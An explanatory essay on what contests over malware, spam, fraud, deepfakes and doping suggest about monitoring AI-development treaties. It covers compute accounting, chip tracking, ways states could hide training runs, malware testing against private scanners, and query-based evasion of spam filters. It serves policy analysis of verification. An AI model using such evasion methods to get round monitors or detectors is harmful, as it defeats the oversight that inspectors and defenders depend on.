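# What contests over malware, spam, fraud, deepfakes and doping suggest about monitoring AI treaties

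## The contests and the treaty question they are used to answer

Adversarial detection is the search for something that another person is hiding, when that person knows about the search and adapts to it. Antivirus firms, mail providers, banks, auditors, analysts of fake video and anti-doping agencies all do this work. If governments agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), inspectors would face a similar problem. They would need to find out whether each government had kept its word, and a government that meant to cheat would study the inspectors. The older contests have run for years, some for decades, and they offer the closest available evidence on how a contest over an AI treaty might go.

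From here on, "detector" means any test, classifier, audit or inspection meant to reveal a hidden activity. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as spam and wanted mail. "Evader" means the person, group or state that hides the activity and adapts to the detector.

### Five contests

Malware is software used to steal, spy, extort or destroy on somebody else's computer. Its author hides what the program does, often by changing the code until it no longer resembles earlier versions. Antivirus firms compare files with patterns from known malware, score unfamiliar files by how closely they resemble malware, and watch how programs behave when they run. When the antivirus program detects malware, it deletes or isolates that copy. The firm usually cannot identify the author, who loses little and can send an altered version the same day.

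Spam is unwanted bulk mail, and spammers hide that each message is one of millions. Mail providers check the message's words and links, the sending server's record, and complaints from earlier recipients. A message that fails these checks goes to the junk folder or is never delivered, and the provider may block the server that sent it. Spammers can be fined or prosecuted, but most of those who are blocked only have to pay for another server.

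Fraud comes in two very different kinds. In payment fraud, a thief uses someone else's card or account and hides that the owner did not order the payment. Just before approving a payment, banks and card networks compare its amount, place, time and device with the owner's habits. If the payment looks wrong, the bank declines it and blocks the card. Owners complain about thefts that got through, so the bank usually learns within weeks which ones it missed.

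In corporate accounting fraud, a company's managers hide its true finances from investors and lenders. Outside auditors, paid by the company, examine ledgers, sample invoices, ask banks to confirm balances and sometimes count warehouse stock. Regulators step in later, if at all. The managers can go to prison and the company can collapse, but the deception may run for years first, with no customer to report it.

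Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that AI systems generate or alter so that they appear to show real people or events. The maker hides the use of AI. To detect it, social media platforms, newsrooms, and banks that check identity by video look for traces left by the AI system in the pixels or sound, a watermark, or a record of where the file came from. A platform may remove or label the deepfakes it detects. Whether the maker faces further consequences depends on the country and the deepfake's purpose.

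Doping is the use of banned drugs or methods in sport. Athletes who dope hide it from national and international anti-doping bodies, which work under a common rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code. Officials arrive unannounced, collect urine and blood, and send them to laboratories that look for the drug, what the body turns it into, or its effects on the blood over time. Athletes who fail can lose medals and several years of a short career. Refusing to give a sample also breaks the rules.

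### Measuring a detector

Suppose an anti-doping agency tests 1,000 athletes, 50 of whom have doped. The test flags 40 of the 50 dopers and 19 of the 950 clean athletes. The detection rate is the share of guilty cases that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 2%. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are guilty, here 5%. Nearly a third of the 59 flagged athletes are innocent, and that share grows as dopers become rarer.

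The example gives the number of dopers, which a real agency doesn't know. The agency can count the athletes it caught, but to calculate its detection rate it also needs the number it missed, which it has to estimate from experiments, confessions or leaked records. Investigators of accounting fraud and monitors of any treaty have the same problem.

Now suppose the agency develops a test for a new drug and wants to estimate the detection rate before it has any results. It might look at how its last ten new tests did in their first year. Those ten tests are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Someone could object that the new drug is a hormone the body also makes, so only the three earlier tests for such hormones belong in the reference class. The estimate might then be much lower. Most disagreement about using malware or doping to forecast AI treaties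 is likewise about which past cases belong in the reference class.

### Detection, evasion and retraining

Image spam in the mid-2000s illustrates the cycle. Filters then worked mainly on words. Their makers trained classifiers on messages that people had marked as spam or as wanted mail, so that the classifiers could weigh the words that distinguished the two. Spammers then put the sales pitch in an image and left the message text empty or harmless, so the filter had no suspicious words to detect.

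Filter makers responded by using optical character recognition to extract the text from the pictures, then ran it through the old word filter. Spammers speckled the background, bent the letters and varied each copy slightly, which defeated both character recognition and filters that matched pictures against a list of known ones. Filter makers then stopped trying to read the words and trained new classifiers on how much of the picture the text covered, which colours the picture used and how the sender had built the file. These classifiers in turn gave spammers a reason to change their images again.

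Spammers moved first in every round, because filter makers needed samples of a new trick before they could retrain on it, and mail got through in the meantime. But the spammers' options also narrowed. They could distort a picture only so far before buyers couldn't read it, and pictures cost more to send than text. Filter makers also got labeled examples from annoyed recipients who reported spam by clicking a button. A treaty inspector who missed a secret AI project, however, might never find out about it, and would then have no example to learn from.

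### What an AI treaty might limit, and two ways to cheat

The most commonly proposed rule is a ceiling on large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a ceiling as a test case because the computing that goes into a run is sometimes a stand-in for the risk of the resulting model. They don't present it as ideal, and they expect that agreements may one day have to cover how developers refine and run models after the main training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that would require developers to test whether a model makes weapons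 of mass destruction easier to obtain, and bar them from deploying it widely until they had dealt with any unacceptable result.

Some proposals for domestic law go further into how companies work. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined US legislation on 30 November that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A treaty could adopt either idea, but inspectors who counted chips would learn little about whether a company had waited the required time.

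A state that had signed a treaty capping AI training could break it in two ways. It could run a forbidden training job at a declared site, a data centre it has reported and opened to monitoring, and record the job as permitted work. Or it could train at an undeclared site, a data centre it has hidden from the other parties. Baker and colleagues apply "declared" to uses of chips rather than to data centres, but their scheme covers both routes. Under it, monitors would check that the reported work was what the state claimed, that it accounted for all the chips' time at known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

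### How monitors would look

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting for declared sites. The site keeps a register of what its chips did, monitors check the register, and the state has to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain unconfirmed. If the smallest forbidden run needs 2 million chip-hours, the site cannot have completed one that month. But if the same gap persists for six months, the unconfirmed hours add up to 2.16 million, which is enough.

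Monitors could check the register by re-running part of the recorded work in a computing centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart say such a centre would be hard to achieve. They could also try workload classification, inferring from power draw or chip readings whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably difficult against a determined state (a later section covers the experiments on disguised training). It becomes more plausible if the state grants temporary access to its code, because monitors would then have correctly labelled examples from the site itself, as the spam filter makers did. Monitors could also limit what the chips can do by restricting the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but could not exchange enough data to join a large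 training run spread over many groups.

For undeclared sites, the same report recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret buildings, because covert data centres may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Small sites are the weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so monitors might have to watch fairly small facilities too.

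Baker and colleagues combine methods in six layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside (taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance without the others. If they are right, an evader who adapts would have to defeat all six. But their evidence is a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and they say that the chip and device layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, and how well these layers work depends on how many accomplices the evader has and how loyal those accomplices stay.

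Both reports are optimistic on balance, but only under certain conditions. Scher and Thiergart think verification of many agreements is likely feasible even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. That assumes governments strongly want to cooperate, but inspectors would worry about the least cooperative government. Baker and colleagues note that if a state refused access, other parties could presume guilt, as they could in nuclear non-proliferation. Anti-doping officials already treat a refused sample in much the same way. It is unclear what penalty a state would face, and Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement.

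### Where US–China diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the public record shows no binding agreement between the United States and China that limits AI development. The two governments have a dialogue, plans for an alert channel and a spoken pledge about military decisions.

At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the dialogue and to the channel, which is for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted a White House fact sheet on the new "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the alert mechanism was not yet working and that contact still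 ran mostly through senior officials.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is useful, but it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centres.

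Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control.

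Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details about their content or timing, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These two positions seem unlikely to lead to inspectors in data centres soon. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) listed the topics of the joint statement that Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued. The list includes United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, but not AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

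Unofficial proposals go somewhat further. In September, US and Chinese security experts, whose dialogue helps to inform official talks, urged their governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a cyber operation. Either government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The proposal builds on the principle that humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed in November 2024, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). It covers military uses of AI, and a ceiling on training would be a separate agreement.

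On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make monitoring easier, since fewer governments then hold large stocks of chips. The controls may also make it harder. Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence because China was building its own, though he thought China was many years behind. An inspector who traced only chips from American designers and their suppliers would miss China's own chips.

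### The question

Has the hider or the finder usually done better in these contests, and would the same be true if a state were hiding AI development from treaty inspectors?

Some malware and spam still gets through every day, but that does not settle the first half of the question, because both sides can succeed at once. A spammer does well if a tiny fraction of a million messages arrives, and a mail provider does well if it stops nearly all of them. A state with one secret training run, however, either completes it undetected or does not. Inspectors have to detect the run before it ends, and a false accusation against a nuclear power would do far more harm than sending a wanted message to the junk folder.

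The second half depends on which past cases are comparable. A state controls its own territory, police and laboratories, which no spammer does, so its project would be harder to find. But the project would need thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and staff who might talk, which would help inspectors detect it. Doping arguably deserves extra weight, because in East Germany and later in Russia the state itself was the evader. The other contests have to be compared feature by feature. For instance, if the evader can practise against the detector beforehand or move to a place where nobody is looking, the comparison depends on whether a government hiding a data centre could do the same.

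## Who has been ahead in each contest, and how it is measured

Most of the numbers from these contests count what detectors caught, which makes them ambiguous. If a laboratory finds more positive samples this year than last, more athletes may be doping, the test may have improved, or officials may have got better at choosing whom to test. Telling these explanations apart requires a separate estimate of how many people are cheating. Researchers have attempted such estimates for doping and corporate fraud, and the doping results are still disputed. For spam, card fraud and malware, the published figures mostly measure volume or money lost.

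### Positive tests

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees testing worldwide, publishes the share of samples in which laboratories found signs of a banned drug or method. In 2024 the share was 0.78%, according to the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) of AFLD, France's anti-doping agency. France's share in 2025 was 0.82%, or 92 samples. The rate varies by sport. For 2023, The Sports Examiner reported positives in 0.57% of 238,827 tests in Olympic sports, while laboratories flagged a possible problem in 2.07% of the 50,038 tests in other sports.

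A country's rate of positive tests is, by itself, weak evidence of how common doping is there. In 2024, India's agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples (Dawn, *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year*, 2025), while China found 43 in 24,214 (Srivastava, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*, 2025). India's rate is about twenty times China's. This could be because Indian athletes dope far more often, because Indian officials pick likelier suspects to test, or because Chinese athletes who dope hide it better.

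### Asking athletes without learning who doped

In 2011 WADA invited researchers to develop a survey that could estimate how many elite athletes dope. They tried it at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope, Cléret and colleagues, 2018) used the answers of 2,167 athletes to estimate that 43.6% of athletes in Daegu and 57.1% of those in Doha had doped in the past year. The sampling error was four to five percentage points either way. According to a later review, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, 0.5% of official tests in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha were positive.

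The method, called randomized response, protects athletes by making each answer ambiguous. The athlete thinks of someone whose birthday he or she knows, without telling anyone who it is. If the birthday falls between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answers whether it is in the first half of the year. If it falls on the 11th or later, the athlete answers whether he or she has knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a banned substance or method. The tablet computer records only "yes" or "no", so a "yes" may come from a clean athlete who was thinking of a sister born on 4 March.

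The researchers can still estimate the total because they know roughly how birthdays are spread. About a third of people have a birthday in the first ten days of a month, and about half have one between January and June. If *d* is the share of athletes who doped, and everyone follows the instructions and answers honestly, then:

share answering "yes" = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × *d*)

Solving for *d* gives 1.5 times the "yes" share, minus 0.25. Of the 1,203 athletes in Daegu, about 401 would have received the birthday question, and about 200 of those would have said yes. The published estimate implies roughly 550 "yes" answers. Subtracting those 200 leaves 350 from the 802 athletes who received the doping question, or 43.6% of them.

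### The dispute over the survey

The same athletes in Daegu also answered a second survey, called the single sample count. They read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so a group with no dopers should average two. The average in Daegu was 1.80, so the first estimate of doping was below zero.

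Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, explained the low average by assuming that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number because it looked safe. The evidence came from a survey option that combined the answers "0" and "5". Athletes who followed the instructions should choose it one time in sixteen, whether or not they dope, but 12.8% chose it in Daegu, about double that rate. After correcting for such answers, Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 21.2% of athletes had doped in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha, where a separate group took the second survey. The margins of error were wide, from 9.7% to 32.7% for Daegu.

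Petróczi and colleagues argued that athletes who ignored the instructions in one survey probably did so in the other. An athlete could avoid the doping question by pretending to have received the birthday question. About half of those athletes would say yes, which would pull the estimate towards 50%, inflating it if the true share were lower. As they acknowledge, this can't explain an estimate above 50%, such as the one for Doha.

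They also suggested that many births in parts of Africa and Asia go unrecorded, and that officials often write 1 January on the forms. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would answer the harmless question, and the answer would always be yes. This could inflate the estimate, but if the true share in Daegu was 21.2%, more than a fifth of the athletes would have had to think of somebody with a 1 January birthday to produce an estimate of 43.6%.

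Petróczi and colleagues also cited researchers who used blood data from endurance athletes in Daegu to estimate that 18% had used blood doping, which raises the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. That is close to 21.2%, but the 18% estimate covers one kind of doping in one group of athletes, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) replied by comparing the two surveys on a question with a roughly known answer. Both had asked athletes in Doha whether they used vitamins or other dietary supplements. The randomized-response survey put use at 70.1%, in line with earlier research that found about 70% among elite athletes. The single sample count put it at 8.6%, yet on forms that athletes filled in when they were tested, about 37% listed a supplement taken in just the previous few days. Petróczi and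 colleagues had conceded that the 8.6% looked low and suggested that athletes might have misunderstood the question.

The reply also offered a different explanation for the low averages. Athletes had to keep a running total in their heads, and some may have lost count. When Ulrich and colleagues allowed for that, the same answers gave at least 36.7% doping in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. They then tested their critics' model on a hypothetical group of 1,000 athletes, of whom 55% had doped, assuming that a quarter of the true statements went uncounted. The model estimated that only 11.2% had doped. The two models fit the real answers about equally well overall, with the critics' model better for Daegu and the new one better for Doha, so the fit doesn't show which is right.

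The supplement result casts serious doubt on the lower estimates, but it doesn't show that the higher ones are correct, because athletes have more reason to lie about doping than about vitamins. In an earlier study of British club athletes, which Petróczi and colleagues describe, randomized response put doping at 55.4% and the single sample count put it at 12.8%, yet the two methods agreed closely on hormonal supplements. Ulrich and colleagues now cite minimum doping rates of 30% for Daegu and 45% for Doha, which allow for several kinds of careless or dishonest answers.

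Other surveys give lower figures. In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote the 2022 critique, pooled 34 studies that hid individual answers in similar ways. Their averages for past-year doping ran from 8.7% to 15.5%, depending on the group. Many of the studies surveyed national, local or recreational athletes, who may dope less than world-championship finalists. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that between 6.5% and 9.2% of American elite athletes reported doping in the past year, and warns that athletes probably underreport it.

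The people who produced these numbers have interests in them. Petróczi, who helped with the original survey, developed the single sample count and chairs WADA's working group on how common doping is. Ulrich's group is defending its own earlier estimate. WADA and the athletics federation disagreed about how to release the 2018 results, which helped delay publication for years, according to Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships*. Still, the federation's independent integrity unit said it had no doubt that doping was significantly more common than positive tests suggested.

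Even the lowest of these estimates is several times the worldwide rate of positive tests. The gap somewhat overstates how badly testing fails, because a test can find only what is detectable that day, while the surveys cover a whole year, in which an athlete may be tested several times. Testing may also deter some athletes from doping or force others to use less, and the surveys can't measure that without a comparable untested group.

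### How the fall of an auditor exposed hidden fraud

The fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a natural experiment in detecting corporate fraud. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when one of its clients, the energy company Enron, collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. The scandal brought down Andersen too, so its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices also began looking for similar frauds.

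*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 former Andersen clients, which faced extra scrutiny, with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. For example, if investigators had exposed fraud at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have exposed only a third of frauds, assuming that both groups were equally dishonest and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients.

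The detection rate depends on how fraud is defined. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered, 34% for accounting corrections beyond clerical errors, 47% for securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits, and 52% for cases that the US markets regulator pursued. Dyck and colleagues pooled the two kinds of misconduct that a new auditor was most likely to find, which gave a best estimate of 33% and a plausible range of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, so Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10% were committing it, whether or not it was ever detected.

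Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest, which would have made ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Shareholder lawsuits were still somewhat more common among former Andersen clients, but there were only 53 cases in all.

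Dyck and colleagues regard 33% as an upper limit on the share of frauds that are caught, because some frauds probably stayed hidden even at Andersen's clients. But 33% could also be too low. Nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections of errors that they would have let pass elsewhere, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a correction doesn't prove fraud. The cases behind the best estimate include 168 corrections and 21 frauds that auditors uncovered. If the 47% rate for shareholder lawsuits is closer to the truth, about 7% of large companies were committing securities fraud in a given year. But the lawsuits don't prove fraud either, since they include allegations that companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

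An earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) estimated that a quarter of corporate fraud was detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in it. The estimate later changed, but in both versions most fraud goes undetected. The evidence is more than twenty years old, and Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounting in 2002.

### Spam, card fraud and malware

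Spam made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024, down from about 85% in 2009, according to the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky sells spam filters, so it benefits from a high figure. The figure also measures how much spam is sent, which is a poor guide to how much people have to read. Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both numbers are right, up to about 15 million still get through daily. But Google is advertising its own service, and it can't easily count spam that its filter misses and nobody reports.

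Card fraud has better figures because victims complain. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter for the card industry, put worldwide losses at about $34 billion in 2023, or roughly 6.5 cents for every $100 spent. Its readers include groups with opposing interests in that figure, since the banks that bear many of the losses want the public to trust cards, while the firms that sell them protection want the banks to worry. The figure leaves out what banks spend on fraud departments and the business they lose by turning away some honest customers. It also doesn't show how many thieves were caught, and a thief whose payment fails can usually try another stolen card.

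The malware numbers are the hardest to interpret. AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus products, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Many of these are the same software with small, automatically generated changes, so the number can rise without any more infections. Antivirus firms report how many attacks they blocked on customers' computers, but those totals grow as the firms gain customers, and they leave out attacks the software missed. Victims' own reports leave out infections they never noticed.

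### Could inspectors measure a treaty in these ways?

Inspectors could copy the Andersen comparison deliberately. They could pick some declared sites at random, examine them far more thoroughly than usual, and compare the violations per site with what routine monitoring found elsewhere. If thorough inspection found three times as many, routine monitoring would be missing at least two thirds. But with only a few dozen sites and very few violations, the ratio would be close to guesswork. The method also can't cover undeclared sites, because inspectors need a list of sites to choose from.

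A randomized-response survey of AI engineers could miss a small secret project. Even if nobody worked on one, about one in six would answer yes because of their birth date, which the method uses to hide individual answers. With 1,200 respondents, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, so the survey could not detect a project that employed one engineer in a hundred. A government could also forbid its engineers to take part, or tell them what to answer.

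### Who is ahead

The table below separates keeping losses tolerable from catching most offenders, because the side that is ahead on one is often behind on the other. Banks keep card fraud to a small fraction of spending, but most thieves presumably remain free to try again. Defenders seem to do worse on both measures against corporate fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimated that it destroys about 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, although that figure combines their detection rate with other researchers' estimates of the damage per fraud.

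| Contest | Best available measure | Who is ahead on limiting losses | Who is ahead on catching offenders | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Google's claim that Gmail blocks over 99.9% | Mail providers | Spammers, probably | Fairly sure about losses, though the figure is Google's own |
| Card fraud | About 6.5 cents lost per $100 spent (Nilson Report, 2023) | Banks | Thieves, probably | Sure about losses; the figure doesn't count thieves |
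| Malware | New malicious programs per day (AV-TEST), a poor stand-in for infections | Unclear | Malware authors, probably | Not very |
| Corporate accounting fraud | About a third detected (Dyck and colleagues) | Managers who cheat, probably | Managers who cheat | Fairly sure that most fraud escapes; unsure of the share |
| Deepfakes | Scores on prepared test collections, which don't show how many circulate undetected | Unknown | Unknown | Hardly at all |
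| Doping | Surveys of past-year doping, from under 10% to 57%, against 0.78% of samples positive | No agreed measure of loss | Athletes who dope | Very sure of the direction; unsure of the size |

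## Evaders who test against the detector before they act

Many evaders rehearse, testing an evasion against a copy of the detector before using it for real. They keep changing it until the detector no longer flags it. This works even against a good detector, because the defender never sees the failed attempts. To rehearse, an evader must be able to run the detector as often as they like without the defender learning the results.

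Malware authors can get both. An antivirus firm has to install its detector on its customers' computers, and anyone can become a customer.

### Private scanners for malware

A multiscanner is a website that runs a file through many antivirus programs and lists which of them flag it. The best known, VirusTotal, serves administrators and security researchers who have found a suspicious file. A malware author could use it too, but VirusTotal stores every file it receives, as heise's *Operation Endgame* points out. Security firms can study those files, so an author who uploaded new malware would be giving a sample to the firms whose products it was meant to evade.

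AVCheck sold the same kind of scan privately and was one of the largest such services in the world, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reported that customers could check files, web domains and internet addresses against many security tools without alerting the vendors.

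Criminals combined AVCheck with crypting, which repackages a malicious program, usually by encrypting it, so that the file no longer resembles known malware but does the same thing when it runs. According to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, criminals disguised the malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service, and deployed it only if nothing detected it. Researchers linked AVCheck's administrators to two crypting services, so customers may have been buying the disguise and the test from the same people.

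On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized AVCheck.net and three crypting domains, which The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* names as Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz. Investigators had bought services undercover to confirm what the sites were for. They had also traced email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. The Dutch police set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. In January 2026 they arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man at Schiphol airport on suspicion of running the service, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left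 for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure.

Neither the prosecutors nor the Dutch police said how much less malware got past antivirus programs afterwards. The US attorney claimed only that there was "one less provider of malicious tools". Similar services existed, and a patient criminal can test malware on a spare computer with several antivirus programs installed. The more lasting gain may be the evidence that the Dutch police say they collected on AVCheck's users.

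AVCheck advertised itself as a "scantime" checker, meaning it examined files before they ran. Antivirus programs also watch what a program does while it runs, so malware could pass AVCheck and still be caught on a victim's computer. Testing in advance helps an evader only against the parts of the detector they have copied.

### Three hundred variants

Suppose an antivirus program catches 99% of new variants of some malicious program, and whether it catches one variant has no bearing on whether it catches the next. A criminal who writes one variant and sends it out has a 1% chance of getting past. A criminal who makes 300 variants and tests them all in private has a much better chance that at least one passes:

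1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

On average three of the 300 pass. Three would also get through if the criminal sent all 300 to victims untested, but the antivirus program would catch the other 297 and the firm could learn from them. The firm loses that chance when the criminal tests them first, because it doesn't see the failures.

The 95% depends on the variants being independent, and real variants aren't, because they all have to do the same job. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Android phones. An app must list every permission it uses, or it will hit an error when it runs. If the malware makes money by sending text messages, every working variant has to ask for permission to send them, and a detector can look for that request in all 300.

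A second detector also catches 99% of variants on average, but all its misses fall in 2 of every 100 malware projects, where half the variants pass. In the other 98, every variant fails because the detector recognises something that no variant can do without. A criminal who makes 300 variants therefore has about a 2% chance of success, compared with 95% against the first detector. The two detectors have the same average detection rate, so to know how well a detector withstands rehearsal, its maker has to know why it catches the variants it does.

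Assuming independence can also understate the evader's chances. The calculation treats the 300 variants as random guesses, but an attentive evader learns from each failure what to change next.

### Searching for the weak point of a filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out mathematically how much an evader can learn this way about a linear filter. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of a message's words, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, "cheap" has a weight of 3 and "pills" a weight of 4. The filter blocks a message with both words, because it scores 7. If "meeting" has a weight of −2.5, adding it lowers the score to 4.5, and the message gets through.

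The spammer knows neither the weights nor the threshold. He can only send a message to a test account behind the filter and see whether it arrives, which counts as one query. He also wants to change as little as possible, because every change weakens the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek wrote the cost of a message *x* as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where *xᵃ* is the message the spammer would ideally send, *i* runs over the features (here, words), and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. If every *aᵢ* is 1, the cost is simply the number of words changed. The question is whether the spammer can get close to the cheapest message that passes, using a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of features. Polynomial means that the queries grow like a fixed power of the number of features, instead of, say, doubling with each extra one.

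For features that vary continuously, such as a sum of money, they proved that an evader can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets past the detector. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, the problem looks harder. Working out whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to understand the filter. He can start from a harmless message that passes and move it step by step towards his pitch, keeping only the steps that still pass. Each step either undoes one change to the pitch or replaces two changes with one. When no such step passes, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would help the message pass more than the spammer's two least useful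 changes combined, so he could still swap those two for it.

Lowd and Meek then tried this on real mail. They trained two common types of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. Both filters were strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail in testing. The simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 attempts.

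| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

At least half of the successful attempts changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more. These figures exclude attempts that failed at the start because no swap of words in the body of the message changed the verdict. This happened in 16.3% of attempts against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who failed this way would usually succeed by starting again from a different pair of messages.

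A spammer can easily run ten thousand queries against a copy of the filter on their own computer. Sending that many to a live mail provider would put thousands of nearly identical messages in one account, which the provider could notice. But Lowd and Meek didn't design their method to save queries, and they say that someone who knew the field could manage with far fewer.

The experiment's main limitation is that its filter didn't change, whereas developers retrain real filters, as the makers of image-spam filters did. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would still help tomorrow. A later paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that polynomially many queries are also enough against a broader family of detectors, in which either the flagged or the unflagged cases form a region without dents or holes. Many modern detectors fall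 outside that family, so the theorems don't establish how hard they are to evade.

### Microdosing

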